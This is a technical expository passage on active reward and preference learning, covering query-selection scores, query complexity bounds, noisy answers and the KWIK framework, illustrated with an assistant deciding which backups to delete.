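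Ten volunteers then answered 150 questions generated by this method. About 70 were enough for the simulated car to drive sensibly, and about 100 for a simulated robot to throw a ball the way a given person liked. Most people wanted the car to drive in much the same way, but one preferred collisions to leaving the road, and another accepted some collisions for the sake of speed, thinking they were near misses.

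### Informative questions that are easy to answer

In one example, a robot that clears plates from a table has to learn how fast to move its arm, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely at first. It could split the range in half by showing one movement at 4.9 metres per second and another at 5.1, but nobody could tell them apart. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), the source of the example, showed that such questions are a built-in fault of the volume score.

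They proved that the expected volume removed is highest when the two options are identical. A person faced with identical options chooses each half the time, whatever they want, so the answer halves the weight of every hypothesis. This removes half of the volume, the most that a question with two options can remove on average, but the robot learns nothing because the hypotheses keep the same relative probabilities. In practice the method works because the search for the best question usually gets stuck on some other question before it finds this one.

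The problem also appears, in a milder form, in the backup example. If the administrator gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the expected volume removed by asking about F rises from 0.32 to 0.38, even though the answer is less reliable. Even D, which would be deleted under all three readings, now scores 0.18. Information gain correctly falls from 1 bit to 0.53 for A and from 0.72 to 0.36 for F, and it stays at zero for D.

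The reason is clearer when the same quantity is written another way:

IG(Q) = H(a | Q) − Σₕ p(h) H(a | Q, h).

The first term measures the machine's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second measures how uncertain the person would be when answering, averaged over what they might want. When the two movements are identical, both terms are one bit and cancel out. The best question is one that the person can answer confidently but whose answer the machine can't predict.

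Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores on four simulated robot tasks, with 100 randomly generated reward functions. Learning was faster with information gain on all four tasks, even when they added an "about equal" option. That option helped the volume score because it no longer rated questions comparing identical movements highest.

They also recruited 15 people for two of the simulated tasks and 12 for a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions, 15 chosen by each score, in random order and without knowing which score had chosen which question. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in every task. In the two simulations, the volume score also produced significantly more pairs that people said they couldn't tell apart. When people were shown the behaviour learned from each set of answers, they preferred the one learned through information gain.

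Part of that advantage depends on the choice model. The program doesn't measure how hard a question is for a particular person. It estimates this from the difference in reward, so it would rate a comparison between two movements as easy if their rewards differ greatly, even if they look alike on a screen.

### When to stop, and other costs of asking

Bıyık and colleagues also gave each question a penalty, c(Q), which could represent how long or tedious it is to answer. The robot asks the question with the highest score, IG(Q) − c(Q), and stops when every score is negative. They proved that this is the optimal time to stop, because later questions are never worth more, on average, than the best one available now.

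The proof compares stopping only with plans that fix the number of further questions in advance, so a plan that responds to the answers can still be worth starting. Suppose three readings have probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, and each question carries a penalty of 0.145 bits. Asking whether the first reading is right yields 0.141 bits on average, so the rule is to stop. But 2% of the time the answer is no, which leaves two equally likely readings, and a second question then yields one bit. A plan that asks the second question only after a no therefore gains slightly more on average than it loses in penalties.

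A more practical difficulty is deciding how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues chose this rate by tuning it on simulated users. Using value of information avoids the conversion if the designer can express the harm from mistakes and interruptions in the same unit, but for many tasks that is no easier.

The form of the question also affects how much effort it takes to answer. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) considers a robot that knows its task but not which side effects people object to, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. The robot can ask someone to approve an action, correct it, rank two actions or demonstrate a safe one. A correction can reveal more than an approval, but it takes more effort, and the person may not respond.

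Their program first groups similar situations and asks more often in groups where earlier answers contradicted its predictions. It then chooses a format based on how much information the format provides, how much effort it takes and how likely it is to get a reply, adding a bonus for formats that have seldom been tried. In four simulated settings, the program learned to avoid side effects from relatively little feedback. The method assumes that the robot already knows how much effort each format takes and that all feedback is correct.

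An efficient question can also give the person a false impression of how much the robot has learned. In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) describe a robot that already knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative comparison may show one low movement that stacks them and one high movement that doesn't, and an onlooker would conclude that the robot is still confused about stacking. The researchers added a term to information gain that rewards questions that show people what the robot knows. Robots that used both terms learned as quickly as ones that used information gain alone, and their users had a better idea of what the robot had learned.

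### Asking a designer to compare reward functions

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) asked a machine's designer to choose between reward functions rather than between two movements, and illustrated the idea with a program that books flights.

Alice, the designer, likes cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward function until the program picks the best flight in its training set, a $7 nonstop. None of her attempts leads it to pick an overnight nonstop flight, so she doesn't notice that she left out a penalty for overnight flights. On the next set of flights, the program books a cheap overnight one.

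An earlier method, inverse reward design, treats the function Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants rather than as the final word. It assumes that she probably chose a function w that works well in the training environment, according to her true reward r*:

P(w | r*) ∝ exp(β E[r*(ξ)]),

where ξ is the behaviour that w leads to in training. This keeps the program from trusting her function too far, but it can't reveal what she thinks of overnight flights, because the only thing she has shown is that the $7 flight is the best of the set.

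Mindermann and colleagues therefore have the program offer her a small set of reward functions, chosen so that her pick is expected to reveal the most about her preferences. Suppose the program has already learned that she dislikes layovers. It offers two functions that ignore layovers and weigh price and overnight travel differently. With one, it would book a $6 overnight flight, and with the other, an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants most, but by choosing the $8 one, she shows that she cares more about avoiding overnight travel than about saving $2.

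Comparing weaker options with each other can reveal more than picking a favourite. Picking the best of five reward functions has 5 possible outcomes, while a series of pairwise choices can reveal the full ranking, which has 120 possible orders.

The researchers tested this on flights with 20 features and on a grid where an agent had to approach some objects and avoid others. The program considered a million possible reward functions, asked 20 questions, and then acted in 100 new environments. The researchers measured regret, the reward lost by acting on the learned function instead of the true one. After as few as five questions, even randomly selected small menus gave lower regret than the original method, and menus chosen for information gain gave much lower regret still.

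One of their results shows how information gain can mislead. They gave some simulated designers a reward that depended on combinations of features, while the program modeled the reward as a simple weighted sum. The program chose questions to reduce its uncertainty, which fell to a low level, but its regret in new environments stayed high. When its hypotheses included the right kind of reward function, it could learn the complicated reward even though the menus contained only simple ones.

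The experiments had no human participants. The program simulated each designer's answers with the same formula and β that it used to interpret them, so the experiments don't show whether real designers could choose reliably between reward functions. The researchers worried that long menus would be hard to use, and they designed an alternative in which Alice adjusts one or a few weights while the program holds the others fixed.

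### Questions whose answers would change nothing

A program that maximises information gain tries to learn every weight in the reward function, including ones that don't affect what it will do. If the disk holds only F-type backups, H1 and H2 both require deleting all of them. Asking about a backup like A would still give the most information, but half of the time the answer wouldn't determine what the assistant should do with the disk. Asking about F would always show whether to delete the backups.

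Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, found the same redundancy in a simulated driving task. They drew 3,000 random sets of weights and computed the best path for each. Many different weights led to nearly the same driving. As a result, the errors of the paths fell into a few clusters, even though the weights were spread evenly over the possible range of errors.

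They chose questions by regret instead. If a car follows path P, which is best under weights w_P, but the user's true weights are w_Q, the regret is

r(w_P, w_Q) = cost of P under w_Q / lowest possible cost under w_Q.

The program looks for two sets of weights that are both still likely, but where the best path under each scores very badly under the other. It then shows the user the two paths. In simulations, this method learned good behaviour from fewer questions than the alternatives, including information gain. The questions were also easier to answer, since two paths with very different scores are usually easy to tell apart.

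Choosing a question by regret is similar to choosing by value of information, but it can lead to a less valuable question. On the disk with one A-type and three F-type backups, the correct decision has zero loss, so the ratio is undefined, but the difference in loss can replace it. The worst confusion is then between H1 and H3, and the assistant would ask, "Delete all four, or none?" An administrator who means H2 would choose "none", since deleting the A-type backup is worse than keeping three unwanted ones. The question therefore separates H1 from the other two readings, exactly as a question about A would, and is worth 2.0. Asking whether to delete the three F-type backups or none would be worth 2.4.

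Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer say which differences between reward functions matter. An acquisition function is another name for a score that ranks queries. The designer supplies a measure f, which is high when two reward functions agree in the respect that matters, and the program asks

Q* = argmax_Q Σₐ P(a | Q) E[f(R_w, R_w′)],

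where w and w′ are two hypotheses drawn at random from those that would remain likely after answer a. If all the likely hypotheses already agree under f, the score has nothing left to gain and the program can stop, even if it still doesn't know the exact weights. One choice of f asks whether two reward functions predict the same choices, and another whether they rank trajectories in the same way. With a suitable f, the formula turns into information gain, which is one special case.

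The measure can also refer to a different setting from the one in which the person answers, so the program can ask about easy cases to learn about hard ones. Ellis and colleagues tried this in three tests. In an artificial problem, the 15 features followed a different distribution after learning. In a simulated feeding task, people's preferences about one robot arm had to carry over to another model of arm. In the third test, the program asked about Reddit comments from a forum for veterinary questions, then had to judge the quality of comments from a philosophy forum.

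The new scores beat information gain in all three tests. On Reddit, however, the version meant to predict choices did better at ranking than the ranking version, so matching f to the goal isn't always best. The Reddit test used real comments but simulated preferences. The researchers generated 50 random views of good writing, each a weighted sum of automatic scores for qualities like offensiveness, reading level and relevance. Simulated users with these views gave answers that matched them about 95% of the time.

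### Do chosen questions beat random ones?

Random questions do well at first, when nearly any answer is informative. Asking about one of the six backups at random yields 0.55 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for the best one. After an answer of "delete" for F, only A and B still separate the remaining readings, so a random question yields 0.32 bits on average, while A and B each yield 0.95. Mindermann and colleagues also found that the advantage of chosen questions over random ones grew as the program learned more.

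In robotics, choosing questions has mostly worked better than asking random ones. Sadigh and colleagues found gains in driving, and Bıyık and Sadigh report that random questions did poorly in simulation because many were redundant. But choosing one question at a time also did poorly on two of their tasks, landing a spacecraft and throwing a ball. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that the search returned mediocre questions, since their batch methods, which picked from a large random sample, didn't have this problem.

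These experiments suit the methods well because the robot usually has to learn a handful of weights on features the researchers picked, and the simulated person's reward function has exactly that form. Several of the later comparisons also test one way of choosing questions against another. Ellis and colleagues, for example, compared their scores with information gain rather than with random questions.

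The results were less encouraging when neural networks had to learn the reward without such features. Paul Christiano and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's choices between short video clips. They trained several networks to predict the choices and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the predictions varied most. They found that on some tasks this led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random. They described the method as a crude approximation and thought it would be better to choose pairs by value of information.

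Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving tried a similar method on language models in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). They trained a group of reward models on people's comparisons of texts and used the models' disagreement to choose which comparisons to request next. This did no better than requesting them at random. The group's average predictions had sensible levels of confidence, but its disagreement was only weakly related to its errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too similar, because they all started from the same pretrained language model and initially differed only in their last layer.

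The ordinary ensemble on Waterbirds failed in much the same way, because its networks learned the same wrong rule. A better score can't fix this, since volume, information and value are all calculated from the probabilities the program assigns to its hypotheses. If every model in the group makes the same mistake about a pair of texts, a question about that pair will get a very low score on all three measures.

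## How many questions are needed

The query complexity of a scheme for questioning people is the number of questions it needs to reach a stated accuracy. For simple families of goals, theorists can calculate this number in advance, and it ranges from a handful to one question for every case.

### The fewest and the most

A yes-or-no question has two possible answers, so k questions have at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers. If two goal hypotheses lead to the same sequence, the assistant can't tell them apart. To be sure of identifying one hypothesis out of n, it therefore needs 2ᵏ ≥ n, or

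k ≥ log₂ n.

The minimum is 10 questions for 1,000 hypotheses and 20 for a million. Doubling the number of hypotheses adds only one question to the minimum, so an assistant can consider many unlikely ones, as long as it can find questions that split them well.

The average number of questions also can't be lower than the entropy, which is 1.485 bits for the three readings of "delete the old backups". If the assistant asks about backup A first, half the time the answer is "delete", which leaves only H1. Otherwise it asks about B, and the answer decides between H2 and H3. The average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 questions, just above the entropy. No scheme of yes-or-no questions does better here, because the first question can identify at most one of the three readings, and this scheme identifies the most likely one first. A program that can ask about any group of hypotheses needs, on average,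 at most one question more than the entropy. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021) credit this result to Claude Shannon in *Noisy searching*.

At worst, each answer eliminates only one hypothesis, and the assistant needs n − 1 questions. Questions A, B and C are of this kind, since each separates one hypothesis from the other two. An administrator who means H2 or H3 therefore has to answer two questions. Two is also the fewest that can guarantee an answer with three hypotheses, since log₂ 3 is about 1.58 and the number of questions must be whole.

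With 1,000 hypotheses, the two numbers are very different. Suppose the administrator wants to delete everything above some age limit, which could be anything from 1 to 1,000 days. Ten questions are enough if each one halves the remaining range, as in the game of high-low. Now suppose the message is "delete the backup we discussed", which could refer to any of 1,000 backups. If the assistant asks about one backup at a time, it may need 999 questions.

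### Always splitting the list as evenly as possible

A program can't always know in advance which of these situations it is in, but it can follow a simple rule: ask the question that comes closest to dividing the remaining probability in half. Many active learning methods are variants of this greedy rule. Sanjoy Dasgupta (2004), in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, proved the first general guarantee for it. Let Q* be the average number of questions that the best possible scheme needs, and p_min the probability of the least likely hypothesis. The greedy rule needs at most

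4 Q* ln(1/p_min)

questions on average.

In outline, the proof says that the best scheme rules out nearly all the wrong hypotheses in about Q* questions, so at least one of those questions must remove about 1/Q* of the probability. The greedy question is at least as good. If every greedy question removes 1/Q* of what is left, the share remaining after k questions is about e^(−k/Q*). After about Q* ln(1/p_min) questions, this share falls below p_min, so no second hypothesis can remain. The full proof is harder because some groups of surviving hypotheses take more than Q* questions to separate.

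For the three readings, the formula gives an upper bound of 9.7 questions, but the greedy rule needs only 1.5. The formula is more useful for long lists. If good questions could separate a million equally likely hypotheses in 20 steps, the greedy rule would need at most about 1,100, which is far more than 20 but still far below a million.

The greedy rule can miss a better plan because it ignores how one question affects the value of the next. The hypotheses may fall into clusters that are quick to search once the right one is known, so finding that cluster first may take fewer questions overall, even if the early questions eliminate little. Dasgupta describes a family of 201 hypotheses, with very unequal probabilities, for which the best scheme averages fewer than 3 questions and the greedy rule at least 50. A better rule might avoid this in particular cases, but Price and Zhou (2023) proved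 in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* that guaranteeing a result much closer to the optimum than a logarithmic factor is NP-hard in general, so no fast algorithm can do it unless P = NP.

Even the best scheme can be slow when the assistant is limited in what it can ask. Suppose the administrator wants exactly two of 1,000 backups deleted, and every pair is equally likely. There are 499,500 pairs, so the minimum is 19 yes-or-no questions. But if the assistant can only ask about one backup at a time, Dasgupta proved that finding both takes at least 125 questions on average.

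### One boundary or two

People rarely need a rule to be exactly right. Suppose the assistant is allowed to get a fraction ε of future cases wrong. For a threshold, such as an age limit, it can collect about 1/ε unlabelled cases, sort them by age, and find where "keep" changes to "delete". Each question about the middle case halves the list, so this takes about log₂(1/ε) questions. With ε = 0.001, that is around 10, whereas asking about randomly chosen cases would take on the order of 1,000.

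A rule with two boundaries can be much harder to learn. Suppose the administrator has one backup for each of the last 1,000 days and wants to delete those "from the bad patch", which was some continuous period. If the bad patch could have lasted a single day, there are 1,000 one-day hypotheses, and each answer of "keep" rules out only one of them. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005) pictures this as a star, with one hypothesis at the centre and the others at the ends of spokes, which questions cut off one at a time. Learning an interval to within ε can therefore take about 1/ε questions, which is no better than labelling examples chosen at random.

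Most of that effort goes into finding the first backup to delete. If the bad patch lasted ten days, an assistant that asks about random days will need 91 questions on average to find one of them. It then needs at most 19 more to find where the patch starts and ends. A longer bad patch would be easier to find. Dasgupta studied a similar problem, with arcs of a circle instead of periods of time, and showed that if every arc is equally likely, the average number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases.

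The administrator could skip the slow part by naming one bad day. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* that, given a single positive example, learning an interval takes about log(1/ε) questions instead of about 1/ε. People are often good at finding such examples. Someone building a hate speech filter can find plenty with a web search, while a random batch of text may contain none.

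One algorithm combines ordinary labels with requests for a counterexample, a case that every rule still under consideration gets wrong. If the target consists of k separate intervals, the algorithm makes at most k + log₂(1/ε) such requests. For three bad patches and ε = 0.001, the limit is about 13. The guarantee assumes that the person will find a counterexample whenever one exists, which is hard for someone looking through thousands of backups.

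Letting the program invent its own cases doesn't remove the difficulty. A halfspace is a rule that adds up weighted features and answers "yes" above some cut-off. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) gives an algorithm for learning one, when the features follow a bell curve and some answers may be wrong, with about

min(1/p, 1/ε) + d × (a power of log(1/ε))

questions, where d is the number of features and p is the share of cases in the rarer class. The first term is the cost of finding one example of that class. If the answers were always right, the program could find one cheaply by asking about absurdly extreme cases, but even a tiny amount of noise makes those answers useless.

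Exceptions to a rule are often rare in this way. If one backup in 1,000 is on legal hold, the assistant would have to ask about 1,000 random backups, on average, to find one. An open question, such as "Are there any that you have to keep?", might reveal the exception at once.

A few unusual cases can also reduce the number of questions needed. Dasgupta describes a problem in which some rules differ on only a small fraction of the ordinary cases, so learning them takes about 1/ε questions. He then adds a very small proportion of a second kind of case, which each of these rules splits in half. The program can search those first, use what it learns to find an ordinary example of each class, and finish with about log(1/ε) questions. However, it may have to look through an enormous number of unlabelled cases to find the unusual ones.

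### Asking about a whole group at once

A question about one backup is easy to answer but may reveal little. In *Active Learning with Simple Questions*, Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos (2024) studied questions about a whole group of cases, such as "Would you delete every backup from March?" The person answers yes or no, and doesn't have to name an exception if the answer is no.

In one example, a hidden straight line divides the points on a sheet of paper into "yes" and "no". A program that asks for one label at a time may have to ask about every point. But two lines can always divide the points into four regions with about a quarter in each. The hidden line crosses each of these lines at most once, so it misses at least one region, and all the points there have the same label. For each region, the program asks whether every point is "yes" and whether every point is "no". After at most eight questions,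 it has labelled about a quarter of the points. Ten rounds of this, each on the points still unlabelled, take at most 80 questions and label about 94% of the points, however many there are.

Kontonis and colleagues proved that, for general families of rules, about d log n region questions are enough to label n cases. About d log n is also the minimum for yes-or-no questions of any kind. The number d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for thresholds and 2 for intervals. For some families, though, a program needs far more questions if it asks only about regions much simpler than the rules themselves.

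In the theory, a question about 500 backups counts as one question, but a careful administrator would have to check all 500 before answering it. A busy one might say yes without thinking of an exception.

### The disagreement coefficient

Thresholds and intervals also differ in how widely disagreement spreads among rules that are nearly right. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, measures this with the disagreement coefficient. Let h be the true rule and B(h, r) the set of all rules that differ from h on at most a share r of cases. The coefficient is the largest value, over all r > 0, of

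P(DIS(B(h, r))) / r,

where the numerator is the probability that a random case falls in the disagreement region of those rules. It is usually written θ.

For a threshold on evenly spread cases, a rule that is wrong on at most a share r has its boundary within r of the true one. The disputed cases fill a band of width 2r, so θ = 2. An interval has two ends, and small errors at both give θ = 4. But if the interval has width w and r is slightly larger than w, B(h, r) also includes rules that mark only a tiny interval somewhere else. Every case is then in dispute, and the ratio is about 1/w. So θ is the larger of 4 and 1/w, which is 100 for an interval of ten days out of 1,000.

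The coefficient predicts how many questions CAL will ask, since CAL asks about every disputed case it meets. Suppose the surviving rules are all wrong on at most a share r of cases. Halving that share takes roughly d/r random cases, where d is again the VC dimension. Only a share θr of those cases is in dispute, so CAL asks about θr × d/r = θd of them and infers the rest. Reducing the error to ε takes log₂(1/ε) halvings, and so about θd log(1/ε) questions. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove a bound with log²(1/ε) instead, along with smaller factors. CAL needs exponentially fewer questions than random labelling if θ is a small constant, but it may need no fewer if θ is close to 1/ε.

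A problem with a high coefficient can still be easy for other methods. Price and Zhou imagine N rules, numbered from 1 to N. For each rule there is one case that it alone labels "yes". Its labels on another log₂ N cases give its number in binary. With N = 1,024, ten questions about the binary cases identify the rule. But the rules disagree on all 1,034 cases, so CAL, which takes them in random order, will usually ask dozens of nearly useless questions before it reaches one of those ten.

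*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) shows that, for the least favourable mix of cases, the disagreement coefficient and nearly all its alternatives equal the star number. This is the largest number of spokes that Dasgupta's star can have, where each outer rule differs from the central one on its own case and on none of the other rules' cases. It is 2 for thresholds and infinite for intervals. If every interval has to cover at least 1% of the range, the star number falls to about 200. When the star number is finite, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to log(1/ε), as it does for a threshold. Knowing that the bad patch lasted at least ten days therefore greatly reduces the number of questions needed for high accuracy.

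### Learning a reward function

A reward function can assign any number to each state, so there are infinitely many candidates, and the assistant can only hope to find one close to the person's. Even unlimited data from one environment can leave several candidates, some of which differ only in harmless ways, such as their units. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) showed that watching the person in a few well-chosen environments can distinguish the candidates that differ in other ways.

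*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a person who has the same private reward function u across many tasks. A considerate driver, for example, cares about other people both when parking and when changing lanes. Each task adds a known reward R, such as points for getting into a parking space, and the person acts to maximise u + R. Two private reward functions are behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task.

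They proved that this happens exactly when the two functions differ by the same constant in every state. Adding a constant doesn't change which behaviour is best, because every behaviour earns it equally. To see the converse, suppose that u − u′ isn't constant, and set the task reward to R = −u′. A person whose private reward is u′ gets zero everywhere and doesn't mind what happens. A person whose private reward is u gets more in some states than in others, and will pick the better of two such states in a task that offers the choice. The units of the private reward matter because the known task rewards provide a fixed scale.

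If the program can design the tasks, it can find u by binary search. Amin and colleagues fix the reward of one reference state at zero and assume every other state's reward is between −1 and 1. In each task, the person starts in a state s and can stay there for good or move to the reference state for good. Staying is worthwhile only if u(s) + R(s) is at least zero, so the person's choice shows whether u(s) is above or below −R(s). The program sets R(s) so that −R(s) is the midpoint of the remaining range, and each demonstration then halves that range. Reaching accuracy ε takes O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations, where O(·) means "at most, up to a constant factor". For example, an accuracy of 0.01 takes seven demonstrations.

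The number of questions doesn't depend on how many states there are, because a demonstration here shows what the person would do from every state at once. Suppose each backup is worth between $0 and $100 to the administrator. The assistant quotes a storage fee of $50 for each and asks which ones are worth keeping at that price. It then raises the fee for those and lowers it for the rest. After seven rounds it knows the value of every backup to within a dollar, whether there are six or six thousand, though with six thousand the administrator has to make six thousand decisions in each round.

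### Rewards when the tasks can't be chosen

Usually nobody chooses which tasks come up. In a second version of the problem, the program proposes a behaviour for each new task, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour only when the proposal falls short of the best by more than ε, which counts as a mistake. The question is how many mistakes the program can make.

Let d now be the number of unknown values in the reward function. The program of Amin and colleagues keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in d dimensions, that contains every reward function still possible. It acts on the one at the centre. When the person corrects it:

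1. The demonstrated behaviour must be better than the program's under the true reward function, but it wasn't better under the one at the centre. This rules out at least half of the ellipsoid.
2. The program encloses the remaining half in the smallest ellipsoid that will hold it. The new ellipsoid's volume is at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the old one.
3. No correction ever removes a reward function within ε/2 of the true one in every value, so the volume can't shrink below a certain size.

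Comparing the ellipsoid's starting volume with its smallest possible volume shows that at most 2d(d+1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes can occur, which is O(d² log(d/ε)). With ten unknown values (d = 10) and ε = 0.01, each mistake may shrink the volume by as little as 4.4%, and the limit is about 1,570 mistakes.

Amin and colleagues show that some mistakes are unavoidable by imagining an adversary who picks the tasks. Each task tests one of the d values, with R set so that the true value is equally likely to be above or below the test point. Any program gets half of these tasks wrong on average. Going through all d values causes about d/2 mistakes and halves each range, and the adversary can repeat this about log(1/ε) times. So every program makes Ω(d log(1/ε)) mistakes in the worst case, where Ω(·) means "at least, up to a constant factor". This bound depends on ε in the same way as the ellipsoid method's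 bound but is smaller by about a factor of d. In the example with ten values, the adversary can force around 33 mistakes, far fewer than 1,570.

The limit covers the total number of mistakes but not when they happen. If the same task comes up every day for a year, the program can copy the first demonstration, learn nothing more about u, and then make a mistake on the first unfamiliar task. The person also has to check the program's behaviour on every task, including those that need no correction. And the person has to be able to put mistakes right afterwards, so the result is of little use when the program has deleted the only copy of something.

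The count rises further if the person demonstrates a single run of the task instead of a complete plan. One run may be unrepresentative, so the program collects a batch of corrections before it updates the ellipsoid. The limit then grows roughly as d²/ε², so making ε ten times smaller can multiply the number of mistakes by 100.

### What wrong answers cost

So far every answer has been right. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability p, independently each time, a yes-or-no answer carries at most

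I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. With p = 0.1 that is 0.53 bits, so the floor for n hypotheses rises from log₂ n to about 1.88 log₂ n. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) compares the search to sending a message over a noisy line, where the message is the position of the target and each question uses the line once. For the three readings of the backup instruction, the assistant needs at least 1.485/0.53 ≈ 2.8 questions on average to remove nearly all doubt, compared with 1.5 when the answers are reliable.

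For an ordered list, such as the 1,000 possible age limits, a program can get close to the floor. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, showed that finding the right place with a chance of error of at most δ takes about

(1 − δ) log₂ n / I(p) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / [(1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)]

questions, and that no method can do substantially better when n is large. The first term is the cost of finding the place, and the second is the cost of being confident about it. With n = 1,000, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the terms come to 18.6 and 5.2, or about 24 questions in place of 10.

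When some answers may be wrong, the assistant needs fewer questions if it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every answer and keeps asking near the middle of the remaining probability than if it repeats each question until the answer is clear. To keep the total chance of error below 1% by repetition, it could repeat each of the ten questions until one answer is four ahead of the other. This means asking each one five times on average, or 50 questions in all. Dereniowski and colleagues found flaws in an earlier proof about the Bayesian approach and supplied simpler algorithms that achieve the same leading term in the number of questions.

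Answers can also conflict with a rule because no rule on the list fits what the person wants. Theorists call this the agnostic case. Let ν be the share of cases that the best available rule gets wrong, and suppose that the program wants to do at most ε worse than that. Price and Zhou cite a lower bound of

Ω(d ν²/ε²)

questions, where d is the VC dimension. The square comes from the difficulty of spotting a slight bias in a coin. The errors may be concentrated in a small group of cases where the answers are nearly half "yes" and half "no", with a lean of about ε/ν towards one side. Detecting a lean of that size takes about (ν/ε)² answers. With d = 10, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 1,000, and halving ε makes it 4,000.

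A program that watches a continuous stream of cases never finishes asking questions. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* notes that, in the worst case, the number of labels must grow in proportion to ν times the number of cases seen, where ν is the error rate of the best available hypothesis.

The greedy rule fails here because one wrong answer can eliminate the best hypothesis. Price and Zhou point out that its questions are also predictable, so the errors could fall on exactly the cases it asks about. Their algorithm cuts a hypothesis's weight by about 18% when an answer conflicts with it, and chooses its questions at random from many informative cases. The number of questions is then within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, if ε is at least some constant multiple of ν.

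For two decades it was unclear whether choosing questions always helps in the agnostic case. Earlier bounds included the disagreement coefficient or a similar factor, which could cancel the whole advantage. Hanneke's *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* showed that it does always help, using an algorithm whose bound has no such factor in its leading term. For every family of rules, the algorithm needs roughly ν times as many labels as random labelling, up to a constant factor, so about a tenth as many if ν is 0.1. This saving is much smaller than the exponential one for thresholds.

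### What the numbers take for granted

Each bound holds only under certain assumptions about the hypotheses, the cases and the answers:

| Result | Is the true goal among the hypotheses? | Cases or tasks | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy splitting | yes | a fixed list that the program can see | always right |
| Disagreement coefficient | yes | random draws from the same source as later cases | always right |
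| Binary search for a reward | yes, with a limited value for each known state | any task the program can design | optimal demonstrations |
| Ellipsoid method | yes, with d unknown values | any tasks, in any order | an optimal demonstration after each mistake |
| Noisy search | yes | an ordered list, with repeats allowed | wrong independently, with a known probability below ½ |
| Agnostic bounds | not necessarily | random draws from the same source as later cases | may conflict with the best rule on a share ν of cases |

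Realizability is the assumption most likely to fail for real goals. As the legal hold example showed, if an assistant's list doesn't include what the administrator wants, the assistant can still become certain of H1 and stop asking. The agnostic bounds allow for this, but they guarantee only the best rule on the list. More questions can reduce ε, but the error ν remains until someone adds a better hypothesis.

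An error of ε means that the program gets a share ε of cases wrong when they come from the source it learned from, but the share may be much higher on cases from elsewhere. In CoinRun, for example, an agent that runs to the end of the level makes no errors as long as the coin is there. The reward results of Amin and colleagues are stronger in this respect, because they cover any task in which the program already knows every state or feature that the person cares about. In the other bounds, all mistakes count equally, so a rule that is right about 999 backups in 1,000 meets the target even if the one it gets wrong holds the only copy of the payroll records.

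Assuming independent errors simplifies the mathematics, but people's errors usually aren't independent. Someone who misunderstood a question will probably misunderstand it again, so ten identical answers from them may provide little more information than one. Gu and Xu mention a version of the sorting problem in which a program may compare each pair of items only once. With any fixed error rate above zero, no algorithm can then reliably put a long list in the right order, even if it compares every pair.

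## Asking for help while acting, when mistakes cannot be undone

Many of the bounds on the number of questions allow a program to make mistakes while it learns, as long as the total is small. An assistant that deletes backups must not make any, because a deleted backup can't be recovered. Cases reach it one at a time, in any order, and for each one it has to act correctly or ask.

### A game in which one wrong answer loses

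Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, described this situation as a game, which researchers call KWIK for short:

1. An opponent secretly picks the true rule from a list of hypotheses that the learner also has.
2. The opponent presents cases one at a time, in any order, including the most awkward one.
3. For each case, the learner either gives an answer or says "I don't know".
4. If an answer is off by more than a small amount ε, the learner loses the whole game. If the learner says "I don't know", it gets to see the answer, sometimes with random noise.

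The learner must win with probability at least 1 − δ, and there must be a limit, known in advance, on how often it can say "I don't know".

If the list of hypotheses is finite and the answers have no noise, the learner can follow CAL's procedure, answering when the remaining hypotheses agree and asking when they don't. Each request eliminates at least one of the n hypotheses, so the learner makes at most n − 1 requests, or at most two for the three readings of "delete the old backups".

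*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) points out that researchers in active learning arrived at this procedure independently. But the proofs that CAL needs fewer labels assume that cases are drawn at random from a fixed source. The KWIK limit holds for any sequence of cases, including one shaped by the learner's own actions. Li and his co-authors wanted this guarantee for reinforcement learning, where an agent's last move affects what it sees next.

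One example is a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other regular is there to keep the peace. The owner has to predict whether each evening's crowd will fight. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible crowds, so an owner who memorised the result for each one might have to say "I don't know" 1,024 times. But there are only 90 ways to choose a troublemaker and a peacemaker, so an owner who reasons about which pair it is has to say it at most 89 times.

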